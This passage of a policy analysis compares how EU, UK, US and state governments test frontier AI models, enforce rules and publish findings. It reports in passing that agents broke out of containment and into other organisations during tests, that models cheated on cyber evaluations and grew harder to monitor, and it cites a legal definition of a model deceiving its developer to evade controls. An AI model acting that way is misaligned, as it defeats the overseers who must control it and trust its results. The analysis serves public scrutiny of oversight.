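The administration has a legal reason to keep the word "voluntary". According to Just Security, it couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a supporting statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. Informal pressure avoids this problem because, if a company gives in to a request, a court has no binding order to review. Officials can therefore get much of the effect of a licence without having to defend one.

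Others think the review is too weak. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the time was too short to find the risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order builds a benchmark that a mandatory system could use, but then rules out such a system. The reported framework widens the gaps by leaving out open models. Developers' internal use of their models is another gap, because the order's 30-day period depends on a planned release. The Hugging Face break-in happened before there was a planned release.

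The two criticisms mostly concern different companies. "Voluntary in name only" better describes the scheme for the leading American developers of closed models. A sudden restriction could damage their large businesses, and in the two clearest cases so far, the government ended up deciding when the public got a model. For developers of open models, and for anyone using a model only in-house, the scheme really is optional or doesn't apply.

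Even where the pressure works, it is a poor substitute for a rule, because it depends on officials noticing a problem, caring about it and being willing to threaten the company. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor launch. This is a hypothetical, and the Center has no evidence that it has happened. But the order sets no published standard that would expose such a decision, and it gives the company whose model was held back no way to appeal.

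## Does any law require a government to act or explain?

A statute can give officials a power to act, which lets them respond to a finding or ignore it. It can impose a duty to act, which requires them to respond once certain conditions hold. It can also impose a duty to explain, which requires them to give reasons for what they did or chose not to do. If they give those reasons only in a private letter to a company, the letter helps the company appeal but doesn't inform legislators or the public.

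American export law gave the Commerce Department the power to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while UK AISI has no power to block a launch. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much broader powers, from asking questions to taking a model off the market. California and New York have narrower laws that mostly concern reporting. None of these laws requires a government to restrict a model because of a test result.

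### Developers' duties in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and document those attacks
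- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while the model is in development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

All four duties fall on the developer. The AI Office does not have to do anything when it receives a report of a serious incident.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then it depended on cooperation, much as UK AISI does. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" from August 2026.

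### The Commission's powers

In the enforcement articles, the Commission usually "may" act, while the developer usually "shall" comply. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, which give the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, and on copies of Articles 90 and 101.

| Article | What the Commission may do | What is compulsory | Who learns why |
|---|---|---|---|
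| 90: alerts | Use its powers after an alert from the scientific panel | The AI Office must tell the AI Board, which represents member states, about any measure | The Commission gets the panel's reasons |
| 91: information | Request documents and other information | The developer must supply them | The developer gets the legal basis and purpose |
| 92: evaluations | Test a model and request access to it | The developer must give access | The developer gets the purpose and reasons |
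| 93: measures | Request a fix, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall | The developer must comply or risk a fine | The developer, under general procedural rules |
| 101: fines | Fine the developer | The Commission must hear the developer first | The developer gets preliminary findings |

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, or 31 experts at full strength, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel must give its reasons. The Commission then "may" use its powers, in the wording of RGPD's *Article 90*, but it doesn't have to investigate or tell the panel why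 it decided not to.

A third of the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This takes fewer votes than issuing an alert, but the Commission can turn it down too.

If the Commission decides to test a model, it can demand much more access than UK AISI can. Its procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August. They let it demand source code, weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, after checking their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

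Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to mitigate a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. A finding by UK AISI or CAISI isn't enough, although it could prompt the Commission to run its own test. Oddly, the condition is looser for the harsher step of asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can do this wherever it is "necessary and appropriate", and the article doesn't mention an evaluation.

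A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same limit applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds information, gives misleading answers or denies access for an evaluation.

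A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A broken commitment is an express reason to reopen the case. This arrangement is firmer than the one that brought Fable 5 back in the United States, where Lutnick's letter didn't define what would count as a breach.

All of this could take months, so the procedural rules add a faster option. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. This power is the closest EU equivalent to the letter that took Fable 5 offline. A developer could argue that the Commission had no authority to create a power to block a launch,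 because the two provisions named as the rules' main legal basis are about how to run evaluations and fining proceedings.

### Who gets the Commission's reasons?

Developers have fairly strong procedural protections. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, give it access to the file, with some redactions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that developers also have the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety, which requires authorities to state the exact grounds for any measure. The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

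A decision not to act is much harder to challenge. The EU treaties allow lawsuits over an institution's failure to act only if it had a duty to act, and the AI Act lets the Commission choose whether to act at almost every step.

Under one exception in the procedural rules, if the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine and then finds no grounds for one, it "shall close the proceedings by a decision". EU treaty law requires decisions to state their reasons, so a dropped case should result in a reasoned document. The rules set no deadline for the decision, and the duty applies only once proceedings are open. If the Commission only reads a company's answers and finds them satisfactory, it doesn't have to adopt a decision.

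The public gets less information. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. The procedural rules allow the Commission to release material that a company calls confidential if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure, but the company gets at least a week to object first. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but neither the Act's enforcement articles nor the procedural rules require it to publish an evaluation, an information request, a measure or a fine. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires the Commission to publish the main content of its decisions, including penalties. The Commission could choose to do the same for AI models, as long as it left out confidential information.

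### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission began enforcement in late August 2026 by asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Virkkunen didn't disclose which companies had received the requests. In October, she told the scientific panel that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

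That topic came up because, over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The Commission confirmed the companies' names on 25 November, about six weeks after Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the AI Office's questions to the companies, some of which came from the panel. The AI Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk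 assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission hadn't announced an evaluation, a mitigation request or a fine in these cases. It was responding to incidents the companies had disclosed, so it isn't yet clear what the Commission would do if its own tests produced a bad result.

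Formal proceedings would matter even if they never led to a fine, because the Commission would have to adopt a decision to close them.

EU officials insist that the Act is strong enough because it lets them threaten huge fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Critics worry more about whether the Commission will use these powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

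The critics have the stronger argument so far. The AI Office has broad legal powers, and four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the office is short of specialists. Pisonero Hernández reported before enforcement began that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. UK AISI has a larger technical staff and no enforcement work. The AI Office will probably have to rely on developers' own answers more often than it would like.

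### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The outcome of the planned investigations may depend on an exemption for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model from the law before the model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

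OpenAI's strongest argument is the plain wording of the exemption, since the model it was testing was still unreleased. Anthropic could make the same argument for any model it hadn't yet released, but the exemption wouldn't obviously cover further tests of a model already on sale.

The Commission's best argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before a launch were exempt. A company could answer that the duty starts only when the model goes on the market, and that developers must then assess the risks from building it retrospectively. This is a possible reading, but developers would then assess the danger of an escape after the chance to prevent it had passed.

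The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that description well, even if the agent attacks a real company.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, so the company appears to have taken the Act seriously. It may nonetheless believe the exemption applies, since a cautious company might report an incident even if it thought it didn't have to.

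If the lawyers are right, most of the Commission's powers begin when a model reaches the European market. UK AISI and CAISI do much of their most useful testing before that. The EU would then have the strongest powers of the three but might not be able to use them until after a model's launch. Only a court can settle whether the lawyers are right, and only after someone challenges a Commission decision.

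### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, gives the state far less power over models. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that builds a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law.

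Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office summaries, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The EU's research exemption could put some of this internal use outside the Commission's authority, so the California office may learn of a danger before the Commission does.

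The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers tampering with model weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agent's behaviour met the conditions for deception.

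SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report from a developer, but not to investigate further, warn anyone or reach a conclusion. The office can choose to pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It can't order a developer to delay or withdraw a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework.

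SB 53 exempts incident reports, the summaries about internal use and employees' whistleblower reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, however, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These reports will give the legislature and the public a rough idea of how often things go wrong. But the office doesn't have to include what it did about any incident, so readers may not learn whether the government responded.

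SB 53 requires more explanation from companies than from the state. Before or when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the redaction. The law doesn't require state officials to provide a similar note when they withhold a report.

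The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to SB 53. The ban would have bound developers, not the state, but it would have given the attorney general a clear reason to sue over a dangerous launch.

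The agreed version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish yearly reports. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply to failures to report and false statements, not to the release of a model that did badly in a test.

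## How much of what governments find is published?

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Results are public for only some of these. The UK has moved from publishing scores without naming the models towards reporting on named models. Every CAISI report on a particular model since 2025 has been about a Chinese one. Both bodies usually publish their findings without saying what their government did about them.

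### Britain's move from colours to names

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested leading models on cyber, chemical and biological tasks, on their ability to act as agents, and on their safeguards. It identified the models only by colour, so readers could compare them but couldn't tell which products had weak safeguards.

The institute started naming models later that year. It and its American counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They tested both models before release but published the reports about four weeks after the Claude model launched and two weeks after o1 did, so outsiders could not check the results in time to question either launch.

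Much of the other testing stayed private. Up to the end of 2025, the titles and summaries on the institute's blog name only five models as the subject of an evaluation, a small share of the more than 30 tested. Its research papers may name others. The five are the two from 2024, plus Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute had tested for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. All five came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

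The Frontier AI Trends Report, published on 18 December 2025, drew on the wider body of tests. The UK government called it the AI Security Institute's first public analysis of trends, covering work since November 2023. It reports overall trends rather than results for each model. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models also completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier.

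Trends like these are more useful to a minister who wants to know how fast the technology is moving than to a hospital choosing a chatbot. The government's announcement says that protection "still varies across companies", but doesn't name the companies with weak protection. It also reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The figure alone doesn't show whether the whole industry improved or just one developer.

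The trends also went out of date quickly. In December the institute estimated the doubling time for the length of some cyber tasks at roughly eight months, and by February it had lowered that to 4.7 months.

The government said the Trends Report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" and didn't assess real-world risks. In the same announcement, Narayan said Britain works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", but gave no example.

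In 2026 AISI published much more about individual models. It reported on the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations in September. In July it found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI called the July analysis its first public one on the gap, so it had apparently been tracking the gap for some time before telling the public.

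Some of the new posts also help outsiders judge UK AISI's own scores. In July the institute disclosed that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Another post showed that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

Up to late October, no title or summary on the blog announced results for a particular Google or xAI model, although posts that compare several models may include such results. The named reports mostly cover what models can do or try to do, not how well their safeguards hold.

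The 2026 posts come closer to stating a response than the Trends Report did. The post on Mythos Preview directed organisations to official security guidance. The July comparison notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings, and urges action before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. These posts advise others on protecting themselves, but don't report what ministers decided about the models.

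### America's reports on Chinese models

As of May 2026, the NIST and UK AISI websites together show five CAISI reports devoted to particular models. Two cover the 2024 joint tests with Britain. The other three are about Chinese models, and two of those are about DeepSeek.

Five reports from more than 40 evaluations is less than one in eight, but the ratio is rough because it isn't clear what CAISI counts as an evaluation. The first DeepSeek report compared three Chinese models with four American ones, which could count as one evaluation or seven.

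The table covers those three reports and two more from July 2026.

| Published | Model tested | A main finding | Government response stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security | None, but the commerce secretary warned against relying on foreign AI |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | None |
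| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models | None |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open model at its release | None |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | Well below the leading American models at cyberattacks | None |

This pattern follows from the centre's instructions. CAISI explained in its first DeepSeek report that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The plan also asks it to assess American systems, but CAISI doesn't mention an instruction to publish those assessments. Chinese models are also easier to report on because their developers often publish the weights, so CAISI can run the models on its own servers without an agreement with the developers.

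The first DeepSeek report served a political purpose as well as a technical one. Lutnick used it to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In the report's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. But Lutnick didn't announce a restriction, a change in government purchasing or any other action.

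CAISI's later reports on Chinese models are more balanced. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI (2026) also noted that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. The reports are still unbalanced in which models they cover.

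American models appear in these reports as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test in which models try to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code inside Google's Chrome browser. The score is the share of milestones a model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. NIST's list of CAISI releases has no separate report on Mythos Preview, so the American government's figures on that model appear only in the appendix to this report on a Chinese model.

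Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) left out even the names of the American models. It compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without giving their number. Those models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 17 for Kimi K3. The report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the browser test, compared with 21% in the earlier report, and doesn't explain the change. The difference is small and may have a routine technical cause, but outsiders can ask about it only because CAISI published both numbers.

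The Kimi K3 assessment is also an example of a finding without a response. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes reported that Kimi K3 had completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, by the Wilson method. Even so, the governments had evidence of a real capability four days before the planned date for publishing the weights, which nobody could reverse.

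The assessment contains no request for Moonshot to wait, no advice for defenders to prepare, and no statement that the governments had decided to do nothing. Britain and the United States may have had no practical way to influence a Chinese company, or they may have contacted Moonshot privately. The published document doesn't indicate which explanation is right.

### The instruction to stop publishing

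On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. The pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which was then a week old.

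CAISI was expected to go on testing models and working with other agencies, so the instruction kept information from the public but not from the rest of the government. It came during a dispute over who should do the testing. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

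Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI was under instructions not to publish any evaluation it might have finished of either model.

It is unclear whether the instruction still applied in early December. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 results five weeks after the reported halt and its Kimi K3 assessment a week later. Its list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. But on 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story on ABC News, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August.

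Taken literally, the Associated Press description is too broad. Most likely, the halt continued for American models, and officials either exempted Chinese ones or let CAISI resume work on them. This is consistent with the list, where all the model reports since June concern Chinese models. But CAISI hadn't published a report devoted to an American model in the 18 months before the halt either, so the lack of one afterwards is only weak evidence that the halt continued for American models. There appears to be no public announcement that the halt has ended.

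Either way, people outside government are in much the same position in practice. CAISI's last separate report on an American model appears to be the one on o1, published in December 2024.

### A test that Congress's auditor published

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had been able to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks with four American products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), despite their safeguards. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) described the results on 18 November. The GAO published them five months after the White House reportedly told another American government body to stop issuing its reports.

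The GAO's job was easier in some respects because it tested commercial chatbots. CAISI also examines unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards and sometimes in classified settings. A report on those tests could reveal a company's plans or help an attacker.

But CAISI also does work that is close to what the GAO did. For its report on GLM-5.2, it tested the safeguards of the public versions of GPT-5.5 and several Claude models. CAISI published those results as a comparison, which suggests that it can report on the safeguards of named American products without revealing dangerous details. Such a report on each major release would fill much of the gap.

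The GAO's result shows only that the safeguards let detailed plans through. The harm depends on how much those plans would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere. The GAO can make recommendations, but it can't order a company to repair its product. Any response has to come from Congress, the agencies or the companies themselves.

### Findings that developers publish

Some government findings reach the public only through the company whose model the government tested. Two examples from Anthropic in June 2026 differ greatly in quality.

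When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published UK AISI's own account of its partial jailbreak, including the limits of the result. Anthropic deserves credit for releasing an awkward finding on launch day. Three weeks later, the company reported CAISI's praise for the safeguards in a single sentence without supporting detail, so readers have to take it on trust.

In both cases the developer controlled what the public saw and when. Readers have no complete list of tests to compare with the published ones, so they cannot tell whether the company left out a less favourable conclusion by the testers. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a company about to sell a product has a reason to prefer good results.

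CAISI's work on Chinese models shows how much the choice of results can matter. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI used benchmarks it had fixed in advance, including some that weren't public, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark, so DeepSeek's figures weren't necessarily wrong, but the model looked better on the tests DeepSeek had selected.

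Developers can also leave out whole subjects. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. CAISI tested all three, with mixed results. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits, but none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it.

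These were the companies' own tests, but developers can be selective in the same way when they pass on a government's results. The problem is probably worst for safeguards. Outside researchers can measure a released model's capabilities, but they can't easily repeat a test that required special access or that covered safeguards the developer has since changed.

A developer also can't explain the government's reasons for a decision. Anthropic published CAISI's favourable verdict on the same day that Lutnick lifted the export controls, but only the Commerce Department could confirm whether the test led to that decision.

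## Why do governments not say how they would respond?

In January 2026, an MP asked the British government what steps it could take to delay or prohibit the public release of a frontier model if UK AISI judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Narayan answered on 14 January that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, and that laws for particular sectors "give powers to take steps where there are serious risks". The only law he named was the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. He also mentioned legislation on chemical and biological incidents, and UK AISI's work with developers to reduce risks.

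None of this would delay a release, because a developer that loses a government contract can still sell its model to everyone else. To delay one, it seems ministers could ask the developer to wait. Narayan didn't say whether they had the power to stop a launch, who would decide what to do and how fast, or whether anyone would tell the public.

Narayan answered two related questions the same day. One was whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action. He replied that his department didn't set thresholds in other departments' areas, and that the Home Office, Foreign Office, Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence manage weapons risks, "including defining thresholds for harm". He didn't say whether any of them had defined one for AI. UK AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, one of the four, so its department could no longer say that only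 other departments define these thresholds.

The other question was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan wrote that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aims to publish results where it can. He used the same phrase in February, when an MP asked whether the institute had tested Grok before its launch, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

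"Sensitivities" could cover almost anything, so it helps to separate five things that a government might keep secret:

- test methods, such as the questions, the simulated networks and the techniques for getting past safeguards
- results, including which models the government tested
- thresholds
- the range of possible responses, and who could order each one
- the decision in a particular case, with the reasons for it.

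Most of the usual arguments for secrecy apply more to methods and results, which concern tests and models, than to the other three kinds of information, which concern the government's own conduct.

### Attackers and cheats

The best argument for secrecy is that details could help attackers. They could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocked it. Detailed results from a biology test could reveal which step in making a pathogen most novices fail at, and how a model helped them past it. Even a table of scores would help a criminal choose the most capable model with the weakest safeguards.

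This is a good reason to withhold many methods and some results, at least until developers have fixed the flaws, though in February UK AISI itself published a technique for jailbreaking closed models. The reason hardly applies to most thresholds. An attacker gains nothing from knowing, for example, that ministers will act when a model completes a simulated network attack in a quarter of its attempts.

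Publishing a very specific threshold could reveal sensitive information. If the trigger were help with one named step in making a weapon, the threshold would point to that step. A cyber threshold based on what a government's own networks can withstand might expose their weaknesses, which could be one reason the American threshold is classified. Officials could still describe the danger more broadly, such as by giving the chance that a novice succeeds.

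Governments can usually disclose their decision without harm once the flaw is fixed. They can also publish a conclusion without the tests behind it. The Straits Times reported that in the letter Burnham had published on 30 November, UK AISI said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. That is a grave assessment, yet the quoted passages wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. But it was a judgement about AI in general, and a warning about one company's product would need more care.

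A second argument is that people can cheat on a test they have seen. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave this as its reason for keeping its methods confidential. A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could train the model to fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability in place. Models can also cheat without instruction from their developers, as they did in AISI's cyber tests, so keeping methods secret doesn't fully solve the problem.

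A government can publish a threshold and keep the test itself private, just as an exam board can publish a pass mark without the questions. CAISI has published scores from tests that it keeps private. But if the developer controls the testing, a public threshold creates some opportunities to cheat. Suppose the threshold is a 25% success rate over ten attempts, and a model's true rate is 30%. The model would score below the threshold, with two or fewer successes, in about 38% of tests. A developer that ran the test three times and submitted only the lowest score would have about a 76% chance of scoring below the threshold.

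A government can guard against cheating by running the test itself and setting the number of attempts in advance. It could also vary the tasks and reserve the right to act below the threshold. The risk of cheating is therefore a reason to design a threshold carefully, but only a weak reason to keep it secret. It is no reason to hide a past decision, because a developer can't change that decision by cheating afterward.

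### Company secrets

Developers show testers unreleased models, the design of their safeguards and their launch plans. Competitors would want all of this information, and some of it could move share prices. Companies therefore have good reason to insist on confidentiality before sharing it, and EU law also requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets.

Much of this information becomes less sensitive at launch. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan said in evidence to Parliament on 8 July that UK AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He had declined to tell an MP much the same thing in January. The article doesn't mention xAI or Meta, so that part of the January question may still be unanswered.

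UK AISI has also changed its approach to sharing results. In December 2025, it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies", and said it had decided that the public also needed "accessible, data-driven insights".

Confidentiality can justify cutting a paragraph about a classifier's design from the published reasons for a decision. But it doesn't justify withholding a threshold or a list of possible responses, because officials write those themselves and need not include a company's proprietary information.

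### The fear of losing access

UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and only legislation could change this, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A company that expected a bad result to become public, or to lead to a ban, might withhold its next model from testing. The government would then have no results to publish and no early warning. This would be a serious loss, because the institute's pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

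In February, an MP asked whether the institute would get a statutory footing. Narayan, the minister, replied that its access was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to change its design, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

There is little evidence so far that governments lose access to models by publishing their findings. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. Two months later, Anthropic let the institute test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. The Mythos Preview findings were easy for Anthropic to accept, though, because the main one, that the model was unusually good at hacking, matched the company's public statements. A report that a company's safeguards had failed would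 be harder to accept. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5's misbehaviour in its tests, but nobody has reported that one caused the other.

The institute's other loss of access in 2026 had a different cause. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

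Britain's discretion about its findings did not protect it from a request from Washington. The US administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Fear of losing access to models is most likely to discourage a government from publishing test results, or decisions that would embarrass a particular company. It could also discourage a government from announcing its thresholds or responses, if the response might be a ban. But secrecy about responses can also make companies less willing to give access, because handing over a model is riskier when they don't know what might follow. Britain's list of possible responses would probably reassure developers, since it seems to consist mostly of advice, warnings and requests.

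### Freedom to judge, and fear of being held to a promise

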